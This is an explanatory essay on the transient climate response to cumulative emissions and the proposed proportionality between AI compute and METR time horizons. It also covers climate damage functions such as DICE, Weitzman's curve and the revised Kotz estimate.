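The transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE, is the warming caused by carbon dioxide divided by all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. It is the product of two factors:

TCRE = (airborne carbon ÷ emitted carbon) × (warming ÷ airborne carbon)

The first factor is the airborne fraction, the share of past emissions still in the air.

The IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of its 2021 science report, estimates both factors for the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled. Before industrialization the air held about 2,190 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, so a doubling adds another 2,190. With an airborne fraction of 53%, people would have to emit about 4,120 gigatonnes to add that much. The warming at that point, the transient climate response, is about 1.8 °C. Dividing 1.8 °C by 4,120 gigatonnes gives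 about 0.44 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes emitted.

The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO₂, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The IPCC first calculated this as a 90% range by combining the errors of the two factors. It then lowered the stated probability to at least 66% because the estimates do not cover every part of the Earth system. This is a simple way to allow for structural uncertainty without estimating its size.

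### Three effects that nearly cancel

Three things change as emissions accumulate:

- Forcing grows only with the logarithm of the concentration. This lowers the warming per tonne.
- Land and ocean absorb a smaller share of the emissions, so more stays in the air. This raises the warming per tonne.
- The ocean takes up less heat for each degree of surface warming, because its upper layers have already warmed. This also raises the warming per tonne.

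Weaker absorption of carbon is not enough by itself to offset the logarithmic decline in forcing per tonne. By the time carbon dioxide has doubled, the tonnes added to the air have caused, on average, 31% less forcing than the first tonnes did. To compensate, the airborne fraction would have to rise by about 44%, for example from 45% to 65%, but the IPCC puts it at 53% for a doubling. The change in ocean heat uptake has to make up the rest.

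MacDougall and Friedlingstein (2015), in *The Origin and Limits of the Near Proportionality between Climate Warming*, put the effects into one formula:

warming = F ÷ (λ + κ)

Here F is the forcing, λ is the extra heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat the ocean takes up for each degree. The paper assumes that κ falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, as it does when heat spreads into a very deep body. The table below uses the paper's values, with an airborne fraction of 45%, steady emissions of about 15 gigatonnes a year and a λ of 1 watt per square metre for each degree.

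| Total emitted (gigatonnes) | Forcing (W/m²) | Forcing per 1,000 gigatonnes (W/m²) | λ + κ (W/m² per °C) | Warming (°C) | Warming per 1,000 gigatonnes (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.08 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | 2.54 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 4,000 | 3.17 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 6,000 | 4.24 | 0.71 | 1.44 | 2.94 | 0.49 |
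| 8,000 | 5.14 | 0.64 | 1.38 | 3.72 | 0.46 |

As cumulative emissions rise from 2,000 to 4,000 gigatonnes, the forcing per tonne falls by 13%. The heat lost to space and the ocean per degree of warming also falls by 13%, so the warming per tonne hardly changes.

The airborne fraction is constant in this table because emissions are steady, and in MacDougall and Friedlingstein's climate model the ocean's share of the carbon depends mainly on the emission rate. Real emissions have grown roughly exponentially, so much of the warming is always recent, and κ falls too slowly to balance the logarithm. But faster emissions also leave a smaller share of the carbon in the ocean and more in the air. When MacDougall and Friedlingstein included this rise in the airborne fraction, the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions was nearly constant again.

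### Physics or luck?

Physics and chemistry explain each of the three effects separately. It is harder to explain why they should be about the same size.

Matthews and colleagues suggested that the same slow mixing carries both heat and carbon into the deep ocean, and the IPCC largely accepted this explanation in 2021. MacDougall (2017), in *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets*, worked out two conditions under which warming would not depend on the timing of emissions. Heat and carbon must move into the deep ocean on similar timescales, and added carbon must divide between air and ocean in about the same proportion as added heat divides between space and ocean. If the proportions are close but not equal, warming is only approximately independent of timing.

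MacDougall and Friedlingstein tested whether the match depends on today's conditions by changing the amount of carbon in the air before industrialization. The range of emissions over which the ratio is nearly constant shifted but did not disappear. They suggested that the proportionality may be a general feature of the Earth system and "not a fortuitous fluke".

But their formula also depends on how fast the ocean takes up heat, and they took that value from a model with unusually fast uptake. The corresponding parameter varied more than tenfold among the 11 other models they examined. With a value from the middle of that group, the warming per tonne in the table would fall by 19%, instead of 2%, between 1,000 and 8,000 gigatonnes.

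Results from five models in the sixth round also contradict the explanation based on shared mixing. In runs where carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, the ocean's heat uptake grows strongly relative to its carbon uptake for at least the first 75 years. Yet warming stays roughly proportional to total emissions from about the tenth year. In two of the five models, the proportionality depends on changes in the carbon stored on land, which the IPCC had judged unimportant to it. On this evidence, the close match is partly luck, and the ratio is reliable only under conditions tested in complex models.

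The historical record is a weak test of whether warming stays proportional to cumulative emissions. According to *Origins and implications of the relationship between warming and cumulative carbon emissions*, any linear carbon and climate system would give this proportionality if emissions grew exponentially, because cumulative emissions, airborne carbon and warming would all grow at the same percentage rate. This broadly explains the past, but not why the proportionality should hold when emissions level off and fall.

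### Newer estimates

Researchers who update the IPCC's carbon budgets every year still used 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO₂ in 2026. The newest evidence concerns the transient climate response and is conflicting.

*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares climate models with observed surface temperatures and satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth. The models that match both have a transient climate response of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, with a best estimate of 2.25 °C, according to IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. With the IPCC's airborne fraction, that best estimate would raise TCRE to about 0.55 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes.

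Observed temperatures up to 2024, without the satellite data, give a transient climate response of 1.81 °C, almost exactly the IPCC's figure. The satellite record began only in 2001, so natural fluctuations could still affect its trends. One of the researchers told IntelliNews that more evidence was needed to confirm the results.

### Working out a carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit, after subtracting removals, with a given chance of keeping warming below a limit. The calculation is

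budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − warming after emissions stop) ÷ TCRE − recent emissions − feedbacks

For a limit of 1.5 °C and a 50% chance, counted from the start of 2026, it runs as follows:

1. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26 °C.
2. Changes in other gases and aerosols will probably add 0.10 °C by the time carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, which leaves 0.16 °C.
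3. After emissions stop, land and ocean keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, while the ocean takes up less heat, which warms it. The best estimate of the net effect is zero.
4. Dividing 0.16 °C by 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes gives about 360 gigatonnes.
5. The average in step 1 describes the middle of the decade, and people emitted 213 gigatonnes between then and the end of 2025. That leaves about 145.
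6. Feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as carbon from thawing permafrost, use up about 7 more.

The result is just under 140 gigatonnes. The published figure, from less rounded inputs, is 130, which would last a little over three years at the 2025 emissions rate.

*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the budget for the same limit and probability at 170 gigatonnes. The 40-gigatonne difference corresponds to about 0.02 °C of warming. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues) estimated 250 gigatonnes as of January 2023 and warned that minor changes in the calculation can cause large relative shifts in a budget this small.

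The next table applies the IPCC's 2021 error estimates to the 2026 calculation.

| Term | Value used | Error | Change in budget (gigatonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | 1.24 °C | ±0.25 °C | ±550 |
| Warming after emissions stop | 0 °C | ±0.19 °C | ±420 |
| Response to other gases and aerosols | 0.10 °C | ±0.1 °C | ±220 |
| Future emissions of other gases and aerosols | 0.10 °C | at least ±0.1 °C | at least ±220 |
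| TCRE | 0.45 °C | 0.27 to 0.63 °C | −100 to +240 |
| Feedbacks | 7 gigatonnes | ±25 gigatonnes | ±25 |
| Recent emissions | 213 gigatonnes | ±10% | ±20 |

The error in past warming alone is about four times the whole budget. The IPCC did not combine the errors into a single range, because some depend on one another and others come from choices that people have yet to make. For example, the 2026 budget assumes that the world cuts emissions of methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths between 2020 and 2050. Sulphur dioxide forms cooling aerosols. If methane and nitrous oxide fall by less, the budget shrinks. A carbon budget is therefore a projection that depends on a scenario, though people often quote it as a physical limit.

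The error in TCRE matters more for higher limits because its effect on the budget grows with the amount of warming still allowed. Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of TCRE, the IPCC's remaining budget, counted from 2020, falls from 900 to 300 gigatonnes of CO2 for 1.5 °C and from 2,300 to 900 for 2 °C. The errors in the temperature terms stay about the same size for both limits.

In its previous report, the IPCC measured carbon budgets from the pre-industrial period, using models that did not exactly reproduce past emissions. Measuring them from a recent decade of observed warming instead raised the median budgets by 350–450 gigatonnes, more than twice the budget that now remains for limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

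### Where the proportionality fails

One limit is that the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions may change at very high totals. The IPCC has high confidence that the ratio stays constant up to about 5,500 gigatonnes of CO2 and medium confidence up to 11,000. People have emitted roughly 2,640 gigatonnes so far. Above 11,000 gigatonnes, some models give less warming per tonne because the logarithmic relationship between CO2 concentration and warming outweighs the other effects, while others keep the ratio constant up to about 18,000.

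Permafrost can make the timing of emissions matter because frozen soil takes a long time to thaw and release its carbon. If people emit the same total more slowly, more of the soil's carbon has escaped by the time they reach that total. In MacDougall and Friedlingstein's runs of the four RCPs, including permafrost raised the warming per 1,000 gigatonnes from 0.52 to 0.60 °C, although these figures also include the effect of other gases. Their model simulated the largest permafrost release of any land model at the time, so the real effect may well be smaller.

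Removing carbon dioxide lowers the amount in the air by less than emitting the same quantity raises it. In seven Earth system models, only 23% of the reduction from a sudden removal of 370 gigatonnes remained after 80 to 100 years, because land and ocean released carbon into the air. When the same amount was emitted instead, the share that stayed in the air was about 4 percentage points larger.

In some scenarios, warming per tonne is about 10% higher once removals exceed emissions, because the deep ocean responds slowly. Other models disagree, and the IPCC has low confidence in this ratio after more than half a century of net removal. Song, Chan and Yeh (2026), in *Observationally constrained global warming hysteresis under CO₂ removal*, built an emulator of warming under net removal because only a few models had simulated it, with widely different results. The Low-to-Negative scenario for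 the next round of CMIP depends on very large removals, so the ratio understates the uncertainty in its late-century temperatures.

Other gases need separate terms in the calculation. Methane breaks down within years to decades, so its warming follows the annual rate of emissions rather than the total. Warming from constant methane emissions eventually levels off, while constant carbon dioxide emissions keep raising the temperature. Nitrous oxide does accumulate, but MacDougall and Friedlingstein point out that it lacks the link between emission rate and ocean uptake that helps keep the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions constant for carbon dioxide.

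TCRE gives only the global average temperature, not regional climate. Two scenarios with the same cumulative carbon dioxide emissions can differ in where aerosols are emitted and how land is used. In single-model studies, these differences affect regional climate, but Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the effects have not yet been consistent across models.

### Which errors the shortcut removes

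A forecaster who estimates warming directly from total emissions largely avoids errors from misjudging when those emissions occur, because the effects of timing offset each other. If emissions come faster than expected, more of the carbon dioxide is still in the air when they reach a given total, but the ocean has had less time to warm and is still absorbing more heat.

Errors in the two factors of TCRE do not offset each other in this way. The IPCC estimates a standard deviation of about 11% for the airborne fraction and 22% for the transient climate response. It treats the two as independent, so their product has a standard deviation of about 25%, larger than either. The transient climate response accounts for almost four-fifths of the variance, so most of the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds remains.

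Some errors reinforce each other. If the ocean mixes faster than modellers think, it takes up more heat and more carbon, and both reduce the warming per tonne. In one model, varying ocean mixing gave TCRE values from 0.33 to 0.57 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2, a span about two-thirds as wide as the IPCC's likely range.

Researchers can calculate the ratio directly from observed warming and emissions, without estimating the two factors separately. One such estimate has a 90% range of 0.27 to 0.60 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes, hardly narrower than the range from the two factors. The range is wide partly because researchers must first separate the warming due to carbon dioxide from the effects of other gases and aerosols.

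Modellers can test whether a simple ratio is reliable by varying the conditions it ignores, such as the speed of emissions or the starting concentration, and checking whether the ratio stays the same. The ratio of warming to cumulative carbon emissions stays nearly constant over a wide but limited range of conditions. A proposed ratio between AI compute and capability would have to pass the same test to be reliable.

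## Whether AI capability rises in proportion to compute

The closest AI counterpart to TCRE comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They note that from 2019 to 2025, METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute AI companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. They argue that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. If so, a forecaster could convert a company's spending plans directly into a forecast of capability.

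Growth here means the number of doublings a year. Compute that quadruples every year doubles twice, so growing half as fast means doubling once.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has four quantities: the time horizon Y, the compute C that goes into training a model, the compute E that goes into experiments, and the efficiency of algorithms A. The product of A and C is effective compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on nothing else:

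Y = F(A × C)

Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F is a smooth function. Their second equation comes from the economics of research and describes how fast algorithms improve:

increase in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ and β are positive constants. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new improvements become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and A slows down. If A grows too slowly, it speeds up. When E grows steadily, A therefore settles at

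growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

The time horizon grows with both parts of effective compute:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow as fast as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of total compute

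Up to this point, γ could change as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues rule that out by arguing that if time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law.

They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute quadruples every year, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient each year and effective compute grows about 15-fold. The time horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If compute only doubles every year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

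The last formula ignores the time that algorithms take to adjust. If compute stopped growing, the formula would give no progress, whereas in the second equation algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months while compute grows quickly, and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

### The missing researchers

The second equation contains experimental compute but no researchers, human or AI. It therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make them better researchers, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their model to the period in which compute is the main bottleneck.

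In an appendix they add research labour. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and on their figures, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff grows slowly, but AI labour could grow much faster. If compute quadrupled every year and research labour grew tenfold a year, a rate invented for illustration, then on the same figures halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by only about 28%.

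### Evidence from two families of models

If the algorithms stay fixed, the model predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon is a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for any set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

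With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because the Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest one. Replacing the actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss raised the share explained to 95%.

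A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better still, at 97%, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also bears only on the first equation. The experiment did not test whether experimental compute improves algorithms, although that effect accounts for almost half of the growth in the model.

Comparing models from different years cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's time horizons against estimates of training compute and found that ten times the compute went with roughly five times the time horizon. With γ at 0.45, the same increase in compute gives only 2.8 times the time horizon. The post acknowledges that its figure includes gains from better algorithms, and that release date predicted the time horizon better than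 compute did.

Whitfill and colleagues used their slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the data hardly constrain how much of the progress came from algorithms.

### A slowdown after 2028

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, AI systems would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be about seven years.

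The delay is longer at 80% reliability because more doublings remain when the slowdown starts. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling adds seven months of delay, so a milestone six doublings away arrives 3.5 years late and one twelve doublings away arrives seven years late. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further. With the curved fit, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

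### Faster growth since 2024

Two months after Whitfill and colleagues published, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend for the whole period is unchanged, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. But a doubling every 89 days is about 2.2 times the long-run pace, so time horizons probably did not grow at a constant rate even before 2026. This casts doubt on one of the two trends that Whitfill and colleagues used to deduce that γ is constant.

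The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Companies started with very little of it and could scale it up quickly without using more compute overall. The post predicted that progress would return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

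By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened. That month METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

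A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold a year. With the values of γ and λ ÷ β that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to produce that, but it has historically grown three- to fourfold. Their projection assumed that compute would grow at about the historical rate until 2028, so it missed the acceleration. If the current pace continues, AI systems will complete one-month tasks (167 working hours) at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins.

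Measurement problems could change the size of the acceleration, but they are unlikely to account for all of the roughly twofold gap between the growth the formula gives and the growth METR measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks matters more, since it shortened METR's doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. As of January, METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also sped up in early 2024.

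The 80% time horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. A METR researcher described it as something of an afterthought, and the curve METR fits has too few parameters to estimate it independently of the 50% figure. The seven-year delay applies to this measure and to month-long tasks, which are hard to interpret because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long human projects need collaboration.

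*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) doubts that METR's measure reflects real work at all. At 80% reliability, time horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work were 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, time horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's and may be closer to the old trend. A constant gap would not affect the proportional formula, which concerns only growth.

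### When compute and AI labour rise together

The missing researchers may explain part of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a composite of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

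The speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the case for acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

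Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute limiting it. That rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. If Davidson is right, the second equation in the model is already out of date.

Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for growth in research compute. Researchers who work faster have more experiments to run, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute along with AI labour. Both inputs probably rose together, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without Anthropic's compute figures.

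OpenAI's models may provide a partial test of whether capability rises in proportion to compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of them predict unseen material from the company's own codebase. Since February 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, pretraining compute stalled while time horizons were growing unusually fast. That would be strong evidence against a fixed ratio between time horizons and pretraining compute, but weak evidence against a fixed ratio between time horizons and total compute, which kept growing.

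### Compared with warming per tonne

| | Carbon | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All the carbon dioxide emitted so far, a physical stock | Compute for training and experiments, estimated from OpenAI's accounts, chip prices and guesses about which chips it used |
| Outcome | Global temperature | Time horizon, which depends on the choice of tasks |
| Relation | Each tonne adds about the same warming | Each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor |
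| Mechanism | Known effects in the air, land and ocean nearly cancel | An assumed equation for research, with a power law fitted to the data |
| Range | High confidence up to about twice the emissions so far | A 10,000-fold range of training compute, in two families of models |

The carbon ratio may change at very high emissions, and the compute ratio could rise or fall. Diminishing returns would lower γ. But a METR researcher thinks there is a good argument that an AI system as capable as people at everything would have an infinite time horizon. A power law gives a finite time horizon for any finite amount of compute, so γ would have to rise at some point.

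The two ratios differ most in how researchers can test them. The historical record is a weak test of both, so climate scientists have run physical models under conditions absent from that record, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. AI forecasters have no comparable model of how research produces capability.

The historical trends alone support many other ratios equally well. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year while time horizons grew about 3.3-fold, so time horizons were also roughly proportional to staff raised to the power 2.5. On that basis, a company could double its staff, keep its compute fixed and expect its time horizon to grow almost sixfold. Few people would believe this, but the two trends don't rule it out.

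Only a period in which compute growth slows while other inputs keep growing can distinguish between the explanations. If compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would also halve in the original model, but would fall by about a quarter if AI labour were growing tenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both compute and staff, so a funding cut would slow both and leave the question open. A shortage of chips or electricity while funding remained plentiful would be a much better test.

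## Turning temperature into economic damages

The last step in a climate projection converts warming into money, and it is the most uncertain. Economists use a damage function, which usually estimates the share of world income lost for a given rise in global temperature. The economist William Nordhaus built one of the first climate models to include such a function. According to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*, Nordhaus called the costs of warming "terra incognita". In 1991 he described a rough estimate, a loss of 1–2% of world output at 3 °C of warming, as an "informed hunch".

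### Nordhaus's quadratic formula

Nordhaus's model is called DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. In the version that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) present in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the damage function is

loss = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in °C since pre-industrial times. The loss is 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C, and it would not reach 100% until 17 °C.

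The coefficient is the sum of three losses at 3 °C, divided by 3². Published studies give a loss of 1.62% of output, a separate study of tipping points adds 1%, and Barrage and Nordhaus add 0.5% for effects that nobody has reliably measured. Nearly half of the total comes from the tipping-point study and Barrage and Nordhaus's own judgment.

Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to using their damage formula for large temperature increases, because they calibrated it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C. They also note that the underlying studies generally omit biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest. The formula depends only on the temperature reached, so it gives the same damage for 3 °C of warming whether that takes 50 years or 200.

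### Two curves that agree up to 3 °C

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, tested how much depends on the shape of the curve. The starting point was an earlier version of DICE, in which the share of output that remains after damage is

1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ 20.46)²)

Weitzman added a second term, (T ÷ 6.081)^6.754, to the denominator. It is tiny at low temperatures and very large at high ones.

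| Warming | Loss, quadratic formula | Loss, Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 9% |
| 5 °C | 6% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |
| 8 °C | 13% | 87% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

At today's warming of about 1.24 °C, the two formulas differ by roughly 0.002% of output, too little for any record of past temperatures and incomes to show which is right.

Weitzman chose the extra term so that the loss would be 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C. Both figures are reasoned guesses. In one survey, experts expected warming of about 6 °C to trigger three of five major tipping points, such as the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. At 11 to 12 °C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person within about six hours. Weitzman did not claim that the steeper curve was correct, and wrote that "all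 damage functions are made up", especially for extreme cases.

The steeper curve also magnifies errors from earlier links. If the world warms by 4.4 °C instead of the expected 4 °C, the loss rises from 3.7% to 4.4% on the quadratic curve and from 8.9% to 13.7% on Weitzman's. Weitzman also calculated the chance of losing at least half of consumption if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 750 ppm of carbon dioxide. Using the same temperature probabilities for both curves, he got about 0.1% on the quadratic curve and 19% on the steeper one. The link from compute to automation in Epoch AI's GATE model has the same problem, because nobody has observed an economy close to full automation.

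### Sectors, weather and pooled studies

One of the three main ways economists build newer damage functions is to estimate the cost of each kind of harm separately, such as deaths from heat, and add them up. Two of the three damage functions in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) are built this way. They can include harms that do not appear in national income, but they omit any harm that nobody has estimated. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses damage functions built from physical models of impacts. It estimates that warming of 3 °C would cost 10% to 12% of world output in 2100, and that keeping warming well below 2 °C would reduce the loss to about 2%.

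Another approach is to compare a country's output in unusually hot years with its output in other years, after removing the effects of anything that hit all countries at once. This captures every way in which heat affects national income, including those that nobody thought to list. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) reports that studies of this kind consistently put the cost of a permanent 1 °C rise at 1% to 3% of output. But a permanently hotter climate can affect output differently from a single hot year. Farmers can change crops if the climate is permanently hotter but not for one bad summer, which would make the long-run damage smaller. The long-run damage could also be larger, because a reservoir that gets a town through one dry year will run out over thirty.

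The third way is meta-analysis, which pools published estimates and fits a curve to them. In the best-known example, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner tried several curves and found a simple quadratic the most robust, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Showing the cost side of the climate equation in a new light* (2017). But the pooled estimates are not always independent. Pindyck's *Climate Change Policy* (2013) points out that Nordhaus supported the damage function in DICE with an IPCC range of 1–5% losses at 4 °C of warming, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of similar models. Pooling such estimates adds little information, as does adding climate models that share code.

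### Damage to the level or to the growth of income

A hot year may lower output only for that year, or it may put the economy on a permanently lower path. Economists call the first a level effect and the second a growth effect. To see how far apart the two are by 2100, suppose (with invented numbers) that an economy would grow by 2% a year without further warming, that the temperature rises steadily by 2 °C between 2025 and 2100, and that each degree lowers output by 1%.

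If warming reduces the level of output but not its growth rate, output in 2100 is 2% lower than it would have been. If each degree instead takes one percentage point off growth every year, the losses accumulate and output in 2100 is 52% lower. The economy is then about twice its 2025 size, rather than more than four times.

A level effect and a growth effect look the same during a hot year. They differ afterwards, because a level effect disappears when the temperature returns to normal, so the economy briefly grows faster than usual. A rebound of 1% is hard to see among recessions, wars and changes in oil prices.

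Pindyck expected warming to reduce economic growth for two reasons. Some harm, such as the destruction of ecosystems, is permanent, and money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or new factories. Pindyck also cited a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced growth but not the level of output. But in 2024 Ishan Nath and colleagues developed a test that distinguishes the two effects, and Bilal and Känzig report that Nath's results imply a 2–3% loss of output for each permanent degree of local warming. This is much closer to a level effect than to growth damage that accumulates indefinitely.

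In DICE, warming lowers the level of economic output but does not directly slow its growth. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises the model because it cannot produce an economic collapse, however large the damages. The paper also objects that economists neglect tipping points and assume that industries sheltered from the weather are safe from climate change.

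### The Kotz paper

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* one of the most widely read estimates of climate damage. They used output data for regions within countries, included daily weather variation, and estimated how long weather changes continued to affect growth. They projected a loss of 19% of income, or $38 trillion a year, for the middle of the century. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that their projected loss for 2100 was 62%, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

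Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, checked the result by removing one country at a time from the data. According to the Daily Herald, removing any country made only a slight difference, except for Uzbekistan, whose economy appeared to have shrunk by almost 90% in 2000. Such statistical methods usually minimise squared errors, so a 90% fall can count as much as 900 ordinary changes of 3%. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100, The Times of Central Asia reported.

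Kotz and colleagues accepted that the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999 were wrong. In August 2025 they corrected them, added controls to limit the influence of odd data, and allowed for regions whose economies move together. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the results:

| Mid-century estimate | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income, averaged over the world's population | 19% | 17% |
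| Loss in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion a year | $32 trillion a year |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

The revised central estimate is close to the original, but it is almost three times what Hsiang's team found when they left out Uzbekistan. A global estimate that can change this much with the treatment of one country is fragile, whichever treatment is better.

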